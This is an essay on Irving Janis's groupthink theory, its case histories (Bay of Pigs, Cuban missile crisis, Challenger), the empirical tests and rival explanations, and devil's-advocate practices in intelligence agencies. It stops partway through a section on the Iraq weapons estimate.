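# Groupthink: Janis's theory, its critics and red-teaming remedies

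## Janis's theory and the Bay of Pigs decision

Groupthink is a theory of how capable people come to make bad decisions together. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis proposed it in 1971 and published a book about it the following year. He held that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop looking hard at their options. Janis used the term for a chain of causes that runs from the make-up of a group to faults in the way it decides, though in everyday speech it soon came to mean almost any shared mistake. He built the theory on case histories, mostly of American foreign policy, beginning with the landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in April 1961.

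The plan for that landing grew out of a smaller one. In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a covert CIA programme to send small teams of Cuban exiles into Cuba to train and lead resistance to Fidel Castro. By November the agency was preparing an invasion instead. Kirkpatrick (1961) reported in *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick* that the budget rose from $4.4 million to more than $46 million, and that the final plan called for about 1,500 exiles to seize a strip of coast and hold it long enough for the shock to set off an uprising. American intelligence put Castro's army at 32,000 men and his militia at 200,000.

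John F. Kennedy inherited the project when he took office in January 1961. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and his deputy Richard Bissell argued for it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, and several White House aides, including the historian Arthur Schlesinger, also took part in the discussions. On 15 April exile pilots bombed Castro's airfields and destroyed perhaps half his air force. Late the next day Kennedy called off the strikes meant to destroy the rest. The brigade landed in the early hours of 17 April. Castro's remaining planes sank a supply ship and drove the others out to sea, and by 19 April the men had run out of ammunition. Military.com's *Assault Brigade 2506 and the Bay of Pigs* gives the toll as 114 dead and 1,189 in Cuban prisons. Many people blamed the cancelled air strikes. Kirkpatrick thought this explanation too simple, since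 Castro's forces might well have crushed even a successful landing.

*Groupthink*, the article in which Janis introduced the idea, starts from a question Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs invasion: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis thought that stupidity could not explain the decision, given who had taken part in it, and that looking at each man's moods and prejudices separately was not enough. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, it occurred to him while he was teaching a seminar on small groups that the president's advisers might have behaved like the ordinary citizens in his research, who tended to seek agreement when they felt strong solidarity.

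### The causal model

In his 1972 book, Janis defined groupthink as what happens in a cohesive group when "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". A group is cohesive when its members are strongly attached to it. Janis called the striving for unanimity concurrence-seeking. He chose the word "groupthink" because it sounded like George Orwell's "doublethink" and he wanted the term to be insulting.

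*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full model as Janis and his colleague Leon Mann drew it in 1977. It starts with the antecedents, the conditions that make groupthink more likely. The group must be at least moderately cohesive, but cohesion alone is not sufficient. The risk grows when the group has structural faults: it cuts members off from outsiders, has no tradition of impartial leadership, lacks rules for making decisions methodically, or draws its members from similar backgrounds with similar beliefs. Stress also adds to the risk. It may come from an outside threat combined with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or from a temporary loss of self-esteem caused by recent failures, a task that seems too hard, or a choice in which every option looks morally wrong.

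Under these conditions, Janis argued, people rely on one another to keep up their confidence, and because agreement reassures them, they seek more of it. This concurrence-seeking has eight symptoms, which lead to seven defects in the decision process. The group surveys too few alternatives and too few of its own objectives. It does not re-examine the risks of the option it prefers or the possible merits of those it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours whatever supports its choice, and makes no contingency plans. These defects make success less likely. Janis thought most in-groups had only a mild tendency of this kind, often too weak to spoil a decision, and that a group with clear roles and good procedures could probably do better than any individual working alone.

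Janis distinguished groupthink from compliance, in which a member privately disagrees but goes along in public, usually for fear of what the others will do. In groupthink, the member internalizes the group's view, coming to believe it and no longer noticing that he is suppressing anything. Janis even expected close-knit groups to show less compliance, because people who feel accepted are less afraid to speak. Internalization is harder to check than compliance, since minutes and memoirs record what people said far better than the doubts they no longer noticed.

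### The symptoms in Kennedy's meetings

Janis illustrated most of his symptoms of groupthink with examples from the spring of 1961. He saw an illusion of invulnerability in the advisers' belief that the United States could hide its part in the invasion, which they held even after news of it began to leak. They also stereotyped the enemy as weak and not very clever. They assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army could not dislodge a small brigade, and that he would not know how to put down an uprising. Janis put much of the blame for these errors on faulty intelligence, but he was struck that none of the advisers questioned the CIA's planners about their assumptions.

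Belief in the group's own morality shows mostly in what members don't say. Kennedy invited Senator J. William Fulbright, a critic of the plan, to address one meeting, then moved on to the next item without asking anyone for a reaction. Direct pressure on doubters could be just as subtle. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let the CIA's men rebut each doubt immediately instead of asking who shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked members for their votes one by one but skipped Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about.

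Schlesinger also exemplifies self-censorship. He had given Kennedy and Rusk his objections in writing, but in the cabinet room he asked only a few timid questions, and he later "bitterly reproached" himself for it. Such silence produces an illusion of unanimity because each person takes the others' silence as consent. Schlesinger remembered "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus", although Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara had very different ideas of what the plan involved.

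Some members go further and become what Janis called mindguards, who protect the leader and the group from unwelcome information as a bodyguard protects against assault. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party for Kennedy's wife and asked why he opposed the plan. Kennedy listened coldly, told him that the president had made up his mind, and added, "Don't push it any further." Rusk did something similar by keeping to himself the objections of three officials outside the circle, including his own deputy, Chester Bowles. In his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State* (1961), Bowles told Rusk that he found the proposal "profoundly disturbing" and warned against proceeding "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop".

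Janis took his examples of the remaining symptom, collective rationalization, from other decisions. Before the United States began bombing North Vietnam, some of President Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of air strikes would get Hanoi to negotiate. When someone asked what would happen if the strikes failed, the answer was that another four weeks would certainly succeed.

The best known of these stories does not fit the theory well. Schlesinger never came to believe in the plan. He disagreed but stayed silent, which is compliance rather than the internalization that Janis made the mark of groupthink.

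### What later records changed

Janis had to rely heavily on what participants chose to publish, above all Schlesinger's memoir *A Thousand Days*. He never saw Kirkpatrick's report. The CIA's director had most of the twenty copies burned. The National Security Archive (2026), a research group that collects declassified documents, obtained the report's release only in the late 1990s, after Janis had died. The State Department has since published many of the memoranda and meeting notes.

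The notes of the meeting on 4 April 1961, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963*, show more open disagreement than the story of a docile group would suggest. They record that Fulbright spoke out against the plan and Rusk opposed it too, while McNamara approved of the general concept. Yet the NeuroLeadership Institute, a consultancy, still repeats a claim about the senior officials that "No one spoke against it." According to the notes, Kennedy said that he would rather slip the men in by groups of 200 to 250, and Colonel Jack Hawkins, the CIA's paramilitary chief, replied that Castro would eliminate such groups one by one. A General Gray wrote the notes up on 9 May, after the invasion had failed, so they deserve some caution. Two days after the meeting, Rusk told Kennedy that the plan was as good as anyone could devise. A follower of Janis might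 see this as a dissenter conforming to the group, though the planners had also changed some details in the meantime.

Schlesinger had warned Kennedy in a memorandum on 11 February that the world would attribute any invasion to the United States, however well the government disguised it. He wrote again on 5 April, after Kennedy privately asked for his opinion. This second memorandum is milder than Janis's phrase "strong objections" suggests. Schlesinger opposed the landing, but judged that its risks only "slightly outweigh" those of abandoning it. Five days later he advised on how to defend it in public, recommending that "When lies must be told, they should be told by subordinate officials." His silence in the meetings may well have kept other advisers from learning that he shared their doubts, but Kennedy already knew his objections from the memoranda.

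Cohesion is the one condition that Janis's model requires, but these papers contain little evidence of it. The administration was less than three months old, and several of the plan's main advocates were holdovers from the previous one. Kennedy also knew that the departments disagreed. In early February he twice asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, whether they had settled their differences, according to a chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces. Bundy answered that Defense and the CIA were enthusiastic and the State Department much less so. On 17 February Kennedy called for an examination of all possible alternatives.

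Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist at Stanford, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions in 1998 using declassified documents, oral histories and newer memoirs. He concluded that Janis had overstated the role of group dynamics and understated that of politics. On his reading, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences and wanted above all to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. Their decisions may have been seriously flawed, but he attributed this to how each president framed his choice rather than to his advisers' wish to stay on good terms.

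The Cuban record gives him a good deal of support. In his memorandum of 5 April, Schlesinger wrote that cancelling the invasion would look like a failure of nerve, boost Castro, and leave the government with a force of angry exiles to disband. Kennedy kept asking for changes that would make the invasion look like a Cuban affair, and those changes weakened it militarily. The planners needed a site with an airfield so that the bombers could seem to fly from Cuban soil, and they moved the landing from Trinidad to a coast backed by swamp. Near Trinidad, a beaten brigade could have hidden in the mountains. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still assumed that the men would take to the hills if they lost. Kirkpatrick found no satisfactory explanation for the lack of any plan to rescue them.

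That last failure is on Janis's list of defects, as is much else in Kirkpatrick's report. But Kirkpatrick found the trouble mainly inside the CIA, whose leaders never put the project before experienced colleagues with no stake in it and never told the president that success had become doubtful. He wrote that the agency had no intelligence that Cubans in significant numbers would join the invaders. Bissell's office disputed his conclusions, and Hawkins blamed the political restrictions. Whichever of them is right, a president whose experts do not give him the facts can decide badly without groupthink. The fear of looking weak in Kramer's account explains why Kennedy leaned towards going ahead, but not why a roomful of intelligent people failed to challenge the assumption of an uprising. On that point, Schlesinger's description of how hard it was to object still counts as evidence for groupthink.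 The decision process was plainly defective, but it is much less certain that a cohesive group's desire for agreement was the cause.

### The other cases and the 1982 edition

Besides the Bay of Pigs, Janis's book examined three other failures, which Esser (1998) lists in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*: Admiral Husband Kimmel's neglect of Hawaii's defences before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, President Truman's decision in 1950 to send troops across the 38th parallel into North Korea, and Johnson's escalation in Vietnam between 1964 and 1967. Janis recounts that when an intelligence officer reported that the Navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu. The carriers were in fact heading for Hawaii. For contrast, Janis also examined two decisions that he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan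 for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

A second edition in 1982 added Watergate, the Nixon White House's attempt to cover up its link to a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters. Janis came to regard it as his best example. He found all seven defects there, and every symptom except belief in the group's own morality. He also drew two new antecedents from the case, similarity of outlook among members and high stress from outside threats. He then added low self-esteem, which he did not see in Watergate. Because part of the model came from Watergate, the case's close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it appears.

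Watergate also raised a problem about cohesion. The psychologist Bertram Raven argued in 1974 that Nixon's men had little team spirit and were held together by loyalty to Nixon and a strong wish to belong. Janis replied that Raven had counted twelve people when only five had made the crucial decisions, and that those five were on good terms at the time. The disagreement matters for the whole theory. If loyalty to a powerful boss is enough, nearly every group of presidential advisers is cohesive, and the condition no longer distinguishes one group from another. But some of the standard examples become doubtful if members have to like each other.

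In 1982, Janis named other possible cases of groupthink, including Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany and the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, but he did not analyse them closely.

### The prescriptions and ExComm

Janis's argument relied more on the Cuban missile crisis than on his other example of success, the Marshall Plan. In October 1962, after American spy planes had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy assembled a committee that became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Janis wrote that its members were essentially the men who had blundered over the Bay of Pigs eighteen months earlier. Kennedy had changed the procedures, and Janis believed that this made the difference. Most of his advice to leaders describes what he thought ExComm and the planners of the Marshall Plan had done.

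A leader should start out impartial and keep his own preference to himself. Robert Kennedy recalled in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the president stayed away from some ExComm sessions so that people would talk more freely. According to an unsigned *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies*, George Marshall, Truman's secretary of state, revealed so little of his thinking that George Kennan, who led the working group on European aid, learned from a newspaper that Marshall had accepted his recommendations. The leader should also make every member a critical evaluator, with a duty to air doubts, and should take criticism of his own ideas well. By Robert Kennedy's account, ExComm members spoke as equals whatever their rank or department.

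Janis wanted the group to split into subgroups from time to time, meet under different chairmen, and then come back together to work out their differences. ExComm did this when one subgroup wrote the case for a naval blockade, another wrote the case for an air strike, and each then criticized the other's paper. Janis also wanted outside experts to attend in rotation and challenge the core members. Kennedy brought in Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, among others. At every meeting that weighed alternatives, Janis wanted at least one member to play devil's advocate and attack the majority's case as a good lawyer would. He believed Kennedy had given this job to his brother.

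Janis recommended that once a group reaches a preliminary agreement, it hold a second-chance meeting where everyone voices any remaining doubts. He modeled this on Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, who once put off a decision because all his managers agreed with it and he wanted them to have time to develop some disagreement. Janis also recommended having separate groups study the same question under different leaders, sending members back to consult trusted colleagues in their own departments, and setting aside time to examine a rival's warning signals and possible intentions.

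Janis called his prescriptions hypotheses because he had no research showing that they worked. He also listed their drawbacks: long debates when time is short, hurt feelings, and a greater risk of leaks.

Janis's account of ExComm has held up less well than his caution. President Kennedy had secretly recorded the meetings, and historians could not hear the tapes until long after Janis wrote. Sheldon Stern, who had been the Kennedy Library's historian for more than two decades, drew on them in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012) to argue that Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* and the other members' memoirs are unreliable. Robert Kennedy presented himself in *Thirteen Days* as a voice for restraint, but Stern found that on the tapes he was a consistent hardliner who opposed the blockade and favoured air strikes. The president stayed calm and resisted both his civilian advisers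 and the Joint Chiefs.

ExComm's members did disagree, and to that extent Janis was right to contrast their meetings with those on the Bay of Pigs. But if the president had to hold out against belligerent advisers, the peaceful outcome may owe more to his own judgement, and perhaps to what he had learned about trusting experts in 1961, than to subgroups and critical evaluators. The committee also largely took the need for a forceful response for granted at the start, and one later reanalysis of Janis's cases counts that opening decision as groupthink. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, endorses Stern's conclusion that Kennedy's administration bore a substantial share of the blame for bringing the crisis about. An account that begins with the discovery of the missiles makes the group look better because it leaves out those earlier decisions.

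## What tests of the theory found, and rival explanations

Janis's model is a chain of causes, so a test may support one link and not the next. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of the model in a quarter of a century, although Webster's dictionary included the word by 1975. In a typical experiment, researchers put students into small groups, vary one or two of the antecedents, and look for symptoms, defects or poor decisions.

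### Cohesion and directive leaders

In 1977 Matie Flowers asked four-person teams to solve the problems of a school that was short of money and facing a possible teachers' strike. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers. She trained some leaders to encourage discussion and others to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Friendship made no difference, and Flowers suggested that Janis's theory might be better if it did not treat cohesion as a critical variable.

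Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment contradicted the theory more strongly. She compared groups of strangers with groups of students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks, giving each group 20 minutes to decide whom a struggling company should lay off. Members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more. Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari found the same in 1986 among business students competing in a management simulation, where the cohesive teams also considered more alternatives. Of the main reviewers, Aldag and Fuller report that cohesion encouraged dissent in that study, while Esser reports that it discouraged dissent.

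Janis himself had expected members of close-knit groups to speak more freely. But if cohesion reduces self-censorship, his theory is odd in treating cohesion as a condition for groupthink and self-censorship as a symptom.

The theory did better in an experiment that John Courtright published in 1978. Cohesive groups that he told to cooperate and limit their discussion voiced the least disagreement, although their solutions were no worse than those of other groups. When Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994, they found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They did find hints of harm in larger groups whose members were attached to one another rather than to the task.

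The evidence on directive leaders is more consistent. Flowers and Leana both found that groups considered fewer solutions when the leader pushed one, and other researchers got similar results with leaders who had a strong need for power. Aldag and Fuller point out that this is true "almost by definition". The supposed cause and effect partly describe the same behaviour, since a leader who promotes his own plan and cuts off discussion of others limits the alternatives the group considers. Turner and Pratkanis also note that the experiments on leadership style showed no damage to the decisions themselves.

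Some evidence also supports the idea that a group's procedures affect its decisions. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori found in 1993 that groups made poorer decisions when they had to agree unanimously than when a majority could decide.

### The historical cases

Janis classified his cases himself, knowing how each had turned out. In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the theory more systematically by analysing the public statements of the main decision-makers. He compared the Bay of Pigs, Korea and Vietnam with the two decisions that Janis admired, the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis. In the groupthink cases, speakers described the issues in simpler terms and referred more favourably to the United States and its allies, as the theory predicts. They did not speak more negatively of the Communist states, although stereotyping the enemy is one of the symptoms of groupthink.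 Tetlock suspected that analysing public statements was not sensitive enough to detect this. The results in Janis's favour are also uncertain, because a government may use simple, patriotic speeches to win support for a policy that it chose through more careful discussion.

In 1989 Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's own accounts. He divided the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions, counting the quick agreement that a forceful response was necessary as groupthink and the careful choice of a blockade as a good decision. This gave him six groupthink decisions and two good ones. In all eight cases the group was cohesive and under external threat, so neither condition could explain why some decisions were bad and others good.

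McCauley then looked for six other antecedents in each decision. Across the six groupthink decisions, he found them present in 21 instances and absent in 15. Watergate was the only case with all six, and without it the count is 15 to 15. In the two good decisions, the antecedents were present in five instances and absent in seven. They were therefore somewhat more common where Janis saw groupthink (58 per cent against 42), but eight decisions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

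McCauley also asked whether members had really changed their minds, as Janis believed, or had merely complied. He found signs of compliance in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, and of internalization in the other four. Leana's experiment also suggests compliance, since her groups adopted the directive leader's solution while privately agreeing with it less. The distinction matters in practice because a leader may be able to use a secret ballot or a private conversation to draw out a doubt that a member is hiding, but not one that the member no longer has.

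Tetlock and four colleagues published the most thorough historical study in 1992. Using books and articles about ten cases, they rated each group's dynamics and compared them with ideal patterns of groupthink and of vigilant decision-making. Their ratings agreed with Janis on his seven original cases. When they estimated the links in his causal chain, faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted concurrence-seeking, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, and the symptoms predicted defects in decision-making. Cohesion and stressful circumstances predicted very little. These results support the middle of Janis's model but cast doubt on its starting point. However, the ratings relied on accounts by writers who already knew how each case had turned out.

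Janis helped test the theory's last link, between defective decision-making and bad outcomes. With Gregory Herek and Paul Huth, he scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for defects in the American decision process. When they found more defects, outcomes tended to be worse for American interests and the conflict tended to grow more. But a careful process does not guarantee success. Tetlock's team judged that President Carter's advisers had been fairly vigilant in planning the failed rescue of the hostages in Iran.

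After reviewing this work in 1993, Aldag and Fuller concluded that there was "little support for the full groupthink model". No study had tested the whole model, and no study's results had all agreed with it. They also objected to studying only fiascoes. Even if nine in ten disastrous decisions came from groups with a directive leader, that figure would mean little without knowing what share of successful decisions did too. People are also more inclined to see a bad process behind a decision when they know it failed. Aldag and Fuller proposed a broader model with neutral labels, such as "number of alternatives" instead of "too few alternatives". Their model also allowed for politics, since members may deliberately go along with a leader to protect a coalition or their own prospects.

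### Recreating Janis's conditions

Defenders of the theory answer that the laboratory studies never produced groupthink. Students who spend an hour on an imaginary company's problems don't have to please a powerful superior or worry about losing a place in a president's inner circle. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, added that a few friends in a room may not think of themselves as a group, and that an invented crisis does not threaten anyone's self-esteem.

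Researchers tried to improve on earlier tests with an experiment on 180 students in groups of three. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name, such as Barracuda, and had members list what they had in common, while other groups listed their differences. To create threat, they told some groups that a camera was filming them and that training courses would show the tapes of groups that worked badly. Every group then had to solve the problem of an assembly line held up by an ageing worker named Joe. Independent coders scored the solutions from 1 to 7.

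| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups under threat did poorly, as Janis would predict, and clearly worse than threatened groups without cohesion. However, groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly. The symptoms were not strongest in groups with both, and members of cohesive groups again reported less self-censorship. These self-reports may be unreliable, since people who have talked themselves into a bad decision may not notice that they did.

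Turner and colleagues attributed the poor decisions to members' efforts to protect the group's good image of itself. If so, an excuse for failure should improve decisions, because members would have less need to defend themselves. In a further experiment, they played music to some of the cohesive, threatened groups and told them it would probably harm their performance. The music had made no difference in a pretest, yet these groups reached better decisions than groups under the same threat that had no excuse. This is some of the best experimental evidence that cohesion and threat together can damage a decision, though it supports a revised theory more than Janis's original one.

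How strongly such results support the theory depends on what it predicts. Turner and Pratkanis distinguish three readings. On a strict reading, groupthink occurs only when all the antecedents are present. On an additive reading, it gets worse with each antecedent. They found no published evidence for either. On what they call the liberal reading, the outcome depends on the particular combination of antecedents. This reading fits the evidence better but rules out much less. If cohesion can help in one combination and hurt in another, the theory needs to predict which combinations will have which effect.

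Researchers have had trouble even showing that the symptoms of groupthink occur together. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 company teams, each of which had recently faced a crisis. They asked about six of the eight symptoms and found that these fell into two clusters. Pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and rationalization were associated with defective decision-making, as Janis would expect. The illusions of invulnerability and unanimity and the belief in the group's morality were associated with fewer defects and with better reported performance (a correlation of 0.47). Teams that had come through a crisis well may have remembered themselves as more united and capable than they were. Confidence may also help teams carry out decisions, however it affects the way they make them.

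In a 1998 review, Esser counted ten historical decisions as well-documented examples of groupthink and thought the laboratory support for the theory's claims about leadership and procedures was respectable. He considered it too early to accept or discard the theory while researchers still disagreed about how to measure cohesion and lacked reliable scales for many of the symptoms. He thought its main value so far was the ideas it had stimulated.

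In the best-known test since then, an experiment published in 2000, Won-Woo Park examined 23 of the model's predictions. Two were confirmed, seven were significant in the opposite direction, and 14 showed no significant effect. Park called Janis's predictions "only partially correct", which Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?*, considers far too kind. Aldag adds that research on the model has become even scarcer, perhaps because supportive findings seem obvious and unwelcome ones seem like heresy. He doesn't object to using "groupthink" to mean relying too much on agreement, but psychologists knew about that danger long before Janis. In 1932, Richard Schanck described how group members all stay silent when each believes that no one else disagrees.

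The complaint that laboratory experiments are artificial is fair, and it limits what the failed experiments can prove. But if groupthink needs a rare combination of prestige, threat and strong attachment, the theory's defenders also have little reason to suspect it when an ordinary committee makes a poor decision.

### Polarization, hidden profiles and cascades

Groups can also go wrong without being cohesive. In group polarization, discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already favoured. People who lean towards a risky plan become keener on it because they hear mostly arguments for it, some of them new, and discover that others are at least as keen as they are. Likewise, a group that starts out cautious tends to become more cautious. Groups of strangers polarize as readily as groups of friends.

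Glen Whyte used this effect in 1989 to explain the fiascoes that Janis had attributed to groupthink. People who must choose between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it often prefer the gamble. If most advisers see their choice this way before they meet, discussion will strengthen the preference. Cancelling the Cuban invasion meant a certain embarrassment, so Kennedy's advisers did face this kind of choice. It is harder to confirm that most of them saw it this way before they talked, because the surviving memoranda show them divided. Whyte regarded groupthink as an incomplete explanation rather than a false one. In 1998 he proposed that a group's excessive faith in its own abilities could explain what Janis had attributed to cohesion.

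A hidden profile concerns facts, whereas polarization concerns opinions. Members can identify the best option only if they pool what each of them alone knows. For example, three managers might be choosing between two candidates, Adams and Baker. All three know the same three points in favour of Adams. There are six points in favour of Baker, but each manager knows only two, which the others don't know. Each arrives believing that Adams leads by three to two, so they can agree on Adams at once without anyone suppressing a doubt, even though their combined evidence favours Baker by six to three.

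In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies of how groups make decisions when facts are divided among their members. Groups spent far more of their discussion on facts that everyone already had than on facts that only one member held. When the facts were divided, groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option than when every member had all of them. Even if discussion brought out all the facts, almost half of groups would still choose wrongly, because members judge new facts by the preference they came in with. The Bay of Pigs decision was somewhat similar, because the Joint Chiefs were still counting on an escape route that the planners had removed by changing the landing site.

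An information cascade can mislead people even when they all reason correctly. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992. Suppose the right choice is equally likely to be A or B, and each person has a private signal that is right two times in three. People choose in turn and see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Someone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own signal.

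Ann's signal favours A, so she chooses A. Ben chooses A too, which reveals that his signal also favoured A, since a signal for B would have left him balanced and he would have followed it. Carla's signal favours B. She now has two signals for A and one for B:

- If A is right, the chance of this pattern is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27.
- If B is right, the chance is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27.

A is twice as likely to be right, so Carla should choose it despite her own evidence. Because she would have chosen A with either signal, her choice gives Dan, who is next, no information. He is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, so a thousand people may end up agreeing based on two signals.

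The first two people are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. Otherwise they disagree, their signals cancel out, and the next person starts afresh. Wrong cascades are a quarter as common as right ones, so in the long run one line of people in five settles on the wrong answer. In a large group, a majority vote based on everyone's private signals would almost always be right.

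Nobody in this example is trying to please anyone, and Carla would willingly mention her signal if asked. Kennedy's practice of polling his advisers one by one could have started a cascade, though real advisers also explain their reasons, which people in the simple model cannot do. From outside, a cascade would look much like groupthink, because people agree one after another and nobody mentions their private doubts.

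### The Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, with seven people on board, became a textbook example of groupthink. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised NASA by teleconference not to launch in the cold, because the rubber O-rings might fail to seal the boosters' joints. NASA officials challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

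James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer searched the presidential commission's report for statements relevant to Janis's model and coded 88 of them. Twice as many indicated elements of groupthink as indicated their absence, and the proportion rose during the last 24 hours. But they found no statements about the group's cohesiveness, so the study could not show that the group met the one condition Janis considered necessary. They also acknowledged that the defects they found might fit any theory of bad decisions. Aldag and Fuller add that the rising proportion could reflect people settling on a decision, as every group must.

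Other readings of the same report add to the doubt because they produced different lists of symptoms. One team found all eight. Esser, returning to the case in 1995, found five and left out the illusion of invulnerability, which he and Lindoerfer had found in 1989. If the symptoms found vary this much between readings, they are not a dependable way to diagnose groupthink.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had been damaging O-rings since the shuttle's second flight in 1981. Each time, engineers studied the damage, found reasons to consider it tolerable, and cleared the next flight through the official reviews. They came to expect damage that the design had never allowed for. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. By January 1986, NASA had years of paperwork treating the joint as an acceptable risk,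 and the engineers had only patchy cold-weather data to argue otherwise.

Vaughan's account fits the evidence better. The teleconference linked 34 people at three sites, working for different organisations, and the engineers argued their case openly before their own managers overruled them. Janis's account partly fits what followed, because when a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. But the engineers had not changed their minds, so their silence looks like compliance with a hierarchy. The belief that the joint was safe enough had developed over five years of routine work, not in a single meeting. After the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, investigators found that managers had similarly grown used to insulating foam striking the shuttle.

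## Devil's advocates and red teams: how they work and whether they help

Janis wanted devil's advocates, and intelligence agencies came to the same idea separately after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in October 1973.

### Dissent as official policy

Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had judged war unlikely. Afterwards it set up a small office called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "on the contrary". According to Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), experienced officers known for unconventional thinking criticized the analysts' assessments and wrote papers against them. They also wrote about possible drastic changes for the worse that the defence establishment did not expect. Their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all major decision-makers, so a manager could not withhold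 them.

Any Aman analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo criticizing his own department's conclusions. According to Kuperwasser, who had run Aman's research division for five years, senior officers did not hold these memos against anyone, yet analysts seldom wrote them. He suggested that the official assessments might already include the analysts' views, but self-censorship would also explain why they wrote so few. Kuperwasser knew the system well but also had a stake in it.

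American agencies had missed the war too. William Colby, the CIA's director, told Henry Kissinger that month that they needed an automatic way to challenge a consensus. His staff tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, then spent most of the year on a formal proposal. Senior officials mostly disliked it. Some argued that an advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone, including him, knows he is playing a part. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a rival assessment the agencies had no reason to believe. George Carver, who oversaw the officers in charge of national estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but it would be rash to assume they always are.

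Colby's staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to change anything. In February 1975 the staff proposed, as a compromise, that an advocate normally take part only when a paper was unusually important or controversial, or when a mistake could do serious harm. No surviving record shows that Colby acted on the proposal. The papers also show no influence from Janis, whose book had come out the year before the war.

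### The Iraq estimate

The word "groupthink" became central to the discussion after American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. In October 2002 they concluded, in a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

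The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed "group think" in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). It found that a shared presumption had led analysts, collectors and managers to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and play down contrary evidence. It added that the agencies had not used their formal mechanisms for challenging such presumptions. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, replied that the committee had taken a year to dissect a document his colleagues had been asked to produce in under a month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, he also said that every national estimate now went through a devil's advocate analysis before publication.

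The political scientist Robert Jervis objected in 2006 that the senators had misused Janis's theory. Janis wrote about small, close-knit groups, but the Iraq assessments came from many people in separate, often rival agencies. Jervis thought the belief that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes spread because it was plausible. Saddam Hussein had hidden a large weapons programme before and had obstructed inspectors since, and his behaviour was hard to explain if he had nothing left to hide. In Jervis's view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

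Jervis's argument is more convincing. The committee's own chairman, Pat Roberts, called Iraq "a global intelligence failure" (PBS, 2004), and foreign services that made the same mistake cannot have done so to stay on good terms with colleagues at the CIA. The Americans did not all agree either, since the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement. But the senators' practical complaint still holds, because a devil's advocate can attack a shared assumption whether people hold it out of loyalty or because each of them separately found it convincing.

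### Working through the aluminium tubes

The CIA's 2009 manual *A Tradecraft Primer* teaches devil's advocacy as one of several "structured analytic techniques", set procedures for exposing the assumptions behind a judgement. A summary called *Devil's Advocacy* divides the procedure into six steps. The most disputed evidence in the Iraq estimate is a good case for practising them. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized en route.

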